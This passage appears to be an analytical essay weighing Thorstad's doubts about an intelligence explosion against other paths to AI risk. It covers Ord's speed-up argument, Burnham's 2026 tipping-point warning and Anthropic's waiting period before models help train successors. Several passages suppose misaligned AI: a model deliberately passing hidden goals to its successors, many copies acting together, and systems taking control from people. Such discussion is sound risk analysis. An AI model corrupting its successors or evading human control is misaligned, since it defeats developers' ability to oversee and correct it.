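Thorstad thinks we shouldn't place substantial confidence in the singularity hypothesis, because research gets harder and runs into bottlenecks and physical limits. Without the hypothesis, Bostrom and Yudkowsky's argument gives much less reason to expect a singleton. Defenders of the argument would also have to show that AI systems could cause, and not only want to cause, an existential catastrophe, meaning human extinction or the permanent ruin of humanity's prospects.

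Thorstad doesn't conclude that AI is safe. Other writers, including Joe Carlsmith, have argued for existential risk without relying on the hypothesis, and Thorstad commends the effort. But their arguments face difficulties that the original avoided. If AI improves gradually, rival projects have time to compete and people have time to react, so it is harder to see how any one system could take control. A defender might reply that rivals offer little protection if they all share the same fault, as millions of copies of one model would. But the copies would still have to act together, and the defender would have to explain why they would.

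Thorstad also questions whether less powerful systems could do enough damage. Carlsmith replaces Bostrom's "cognitive superpowers" with more ordinary abilities, such as hacking, raising money, influencing people and gaining access to weapons. Thorstad points out that even someone who used every existing nuclear weapon to try to kill everyone would probably fall far short of an existential catastrophe. This is a good reply to anyone who infers that AI could end humanity because it could do great harm, but it gives no reason to worry less about disasters that would kill millions of people without ending humanity.

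The last difficulty is urgency. There is less reason to work on a distant threat now, because safety research on today's systems may be useless for later ones, and future generations will know more and have more money to spend on the problem. But doubts about an explosion are not a good reason to expect that dangerous systems are far off. The premise concerns how AI improves once it does the designing, not when it will be able to. AI could reach the human level by 2030 and improve slowly after that. METR's time horizons have been rising rapidly even though people still direct the research.

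#### Priorities

Thorstad says the singularity hypothesis has helped move charitable donations from global health to preventing an AI catastrophe. How much of that money should move back depends on how much of the risk requires an intelligence explosion. According to *AI Governance Should Prioritize Control and Knowledge Boundaries Over Limiting Intelligence* (2026), several researchers think people often misread the case for AI risk as a single story in which every step has to come true. These researchers propose setting out the different paths to catastrophe separately.

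Suppose, with invented numbers, that there is a 10% chance of catastrophe through an intelligence explosion and an independent 5% chance through other routes, for a total of 14.5%. If someone reads Thorstad and lowers the first figure to 1%, the total falls to about 6%, which is less than half the original risk but still large.

Other writers treat an explosion as a possibility to guard against. *Confronting Catastrophic Risk* (2025), which argues that states have an international obligation to regulate AI, accepts that diminishing returns might make a fast takeoff unachievable, but holds that it would be imprudent to rule out an explosion. *Ethics of Artificial Intelligence* (2025) considers the risk worth discussing even if it is very unlikely. Such arguments give good reason to study the possibility and take cheap precautions. But deciding how much to spend on it instead of on malaria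 requires at least a rough probability, so Thorstad's doubts matter for that decision.

Thorstad also considers windfall clauses, which would bind AI companies to share profits above a certain level. Few policies are more important if an intelligence explosion is coming, but Thorstad thinks the clauses are still worthwhile, though less urgent, if it isn't. The inference that they would be less urgent is weaker, because AI companies could make runaway profits without an intelligence explosion. In Erdil and Besiroglu's model, the economy can grow explosively by building more AI workers, none of them smarter than the first. Thorstad calls weaker economic claims of this kind contentious but worth serious consideration, and doesn't try to refute them.

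### Danger without an explosion

AI can become dangerous through the kind of progress people already make. A model that helps a criminal break into a hospital's computers has to be good at hacking, but it doesn't have to be able to design a better model. The UK's prime minister, Andy Burnham, told a parliamentary committee that there were more AI-assisted cyberattacks in November 2026 than in the previous six months combined (The Straits Times, *Britain's Burnham warns AI could outpace human control*, 2026). *AI Risk Skepticism, A Comprehensive Survey* (2023) also argues that a limited AI can still be destructive, and that growth doesn't have to be infinite to produce a dangerous system.

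A very large number of human-level systems might also be enough. A critic who replied to Thorstad online granted that fast growth in AI research wouldn't prove that machines will become orders of magnitude smarter than people, but argued that much of the same conclusion follows in practice if AI supplies orders of magnitude more intellectual labour than people do. This is plausible. If AI systems did 99% of the world's research, engineering and administration, people would depend on them and could check only a tiny part of their work, even if no system was cleverer than a good engineer. But the argument still needs a reason to think the systems would turn against people, or that someone would direct them to. Bostrom and Yudkowsky's argument needs one too, which is why it includes two claims about goals.

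#### A decade of progress each year

Ord argues that a constant speed-up could be dangerous even if the shape of the growth curve didn't change. If AI made progress ten times as fast, each year would bring a decade of progress at the human pace. Capability that used to double every year would double about every five weeks and grow about a thousandfold in a year. That is still exponential growth (p = 1), and it doesn't require any system to find the next step easier than its predecessor did.

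During a three-month safety test, AI would advance as far as it used to in two and a half years. A company three months ahead of its rival would have a system 5.7 times as capable as its rival's, compared with 1.2 times at the old pace. So two dangers people associate with an explosion, a wide lead and too little time to learn, could also come from faster progress alone.

This is a strong reply to sceptics who expect society to have time as long as there is no explosion. But it assumes that AI speeds up the development of dangerous abilities more than it speeds up safety research and government, which Ord thinks is likely. A tenfold speed-up is also a large assumption. METR's estimate for Anthropic was only about twofold, and a shortage of compute for experiments could limit the contribution of extra AI researchers.

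#### Faults that pass to successors

Another risk comes from handing AI development over to AI systems. The *Technical primer* (November 2026) from the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests advanced AI models, explains that the more of this work AI systems do, the more each generation shapes the next. Ord describes an extreme case, in which a single AI with goals its developers never intended deliberately corrupts all its successors. A model could pass on a hidden goal to a successor that is only 1% better than itself, or no better at all.

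The institute says that nobody knows how far or how fast the automation of AI research will go, and that progress could slow down or speed up. It argues that automation could lead to AI that is capable of cyberattacks and biological misuse sooner, and that faster progress could outpace efforts to measure those abilities, assess the risks and test safeguards. This argument requires AI to speed up research by a worthwhile amount, but it does not depend on the proportionality thesis.

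### The premise in current policy

On 30 November 2026, Burnham warned that the world is approaching "a dangerous tipping point" as AI advances towards systems that could build themselves without human control. The statement, *We need to draw a line in the sand* (Prime Minister's Office, 2026), describes this as the point where AI can improve itself without human direction, in ways people can't fully understand or be sure of controlling.

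Burnham's warning is mainly about control and doesn't require an explosion. "Tipping point" suggests a threshold beyond which progress feeds on itself, as in the growth models when r is above 1. But AI could build its successors without human direction even if r were 0.5, though each doubling would take longer than the last. Scribner (2026) makes the same distinction in *The AI doomsday fear hidden in self-improving AI*, writing that self-improvement isn't dangerous by itself and that the fear is of rogue AI agents combined with a lack of human control.

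Burnham does rely on a forecast about speed. He cited a letter from the AI Security Institute, which remains "highly uncertain" but believes that AI capabilities could advance faster than people's ability to oversee and control them.

Burnham wants the G20, a group of the world's largest economies, to agree on four principles: people can tell when AI is going wrong and step in, developers disclose risks and incidents, independent experts check how developers manage the risks, and AI serves the public good. All four make sense whether feedback is strong or weak. Its strength matters more for the timetable. The leaders' summit is in November 2027, and Burnham accepts that the world can't wait that long to act. If METR's current trend continues without speeding up, models will by then complete tasks about ten times as long as today's.

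Burnham also wants human control "at every level" of AI development, according to ABC News' *UK's Burnham warns the world is at an AI tipping point* (2026). If that meant people had to approve each new generation, each generation would take at least as long as its approval. This would limit an explosion, and it would give people a chance to catch a corrupted successor even if no explosion was coming.

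#### Anthropic's waiting period

Anthropic has adopted a measure aimed at the feedback loop. In September, its chief executive, Dario Amodei, argued in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026) for slowing the growth of capabilities so that risk prevention could keep up. In November he announced that Anthropic will wait 14 days after training any model that advances the frontier before using it for research on making future models more capable. *AI: Dario's 'Pacing 2.0'* (Parekh, 2026) reports that Amodei wants the law to require a wait of 60 to 90 days.

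With a 14-day wait, at most 26 models a year can help build their successors. That rules out a singularity by this route, but not very fast growth. If each model were twice as capable as the last, 26 generations would multiply capability by about 67 million. A 90-day wait would allow only four generations a year, and capability would rise 16-fold. Häggström (2026), in *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, finds the pledge wholly inadequate. He supposes that six generations might be enough to reach a critical level once self-improvement takes off, which would mean 84 days of waiting at 14 days each.

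If feedback is weak, the 14-day wait slows progress even less, because older models can carry on with the research and the new one wouldn't have added much. The wait could still be useful if Anthropic used the time to check the new model for hidden goals before letting it work on its successor.

Many other measures don't depend on strong feedback. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) writes that the risk of misuse depends on developers' safeguards and how developers test them. The risk of losing control depends on how carefully they train a model, how well they can see what it is doing internally, and whether they hold it back when something looks wrong. The table compares these measures with those aimed at self-improvement, some of which Ord suggests.

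| Measure | If feedback is strong | If feedback is weak |
|---|---|---|
| Waiting period before a new model works on its successor | Limits how many gains can build on one another in a year | Hardly affects the pace, but allows time for checks |
| Ban on some methods of self-improvement | Might prevent an explosion | Gives up useful research, mainly to keep people in control |
| Reports of generation times | Could give early warning of an explosion | Tell governments little about the danger |
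| Safeguards against cyberattacks and biological misuse | Essential, and must be ready early | Essential |
| Independent testing and incident reports | Essential, but may be too slow | Essential, with more time to learn from mistakes |

Ord also mentions a monthly limit on gains in capability, which is hard to place in either column. It would restrict companies whenever progress was fast, even if the cause was more chips or more human researchers. Someone who rejects the law of intelligence but fears a tenfold speed-up could therefore support it.
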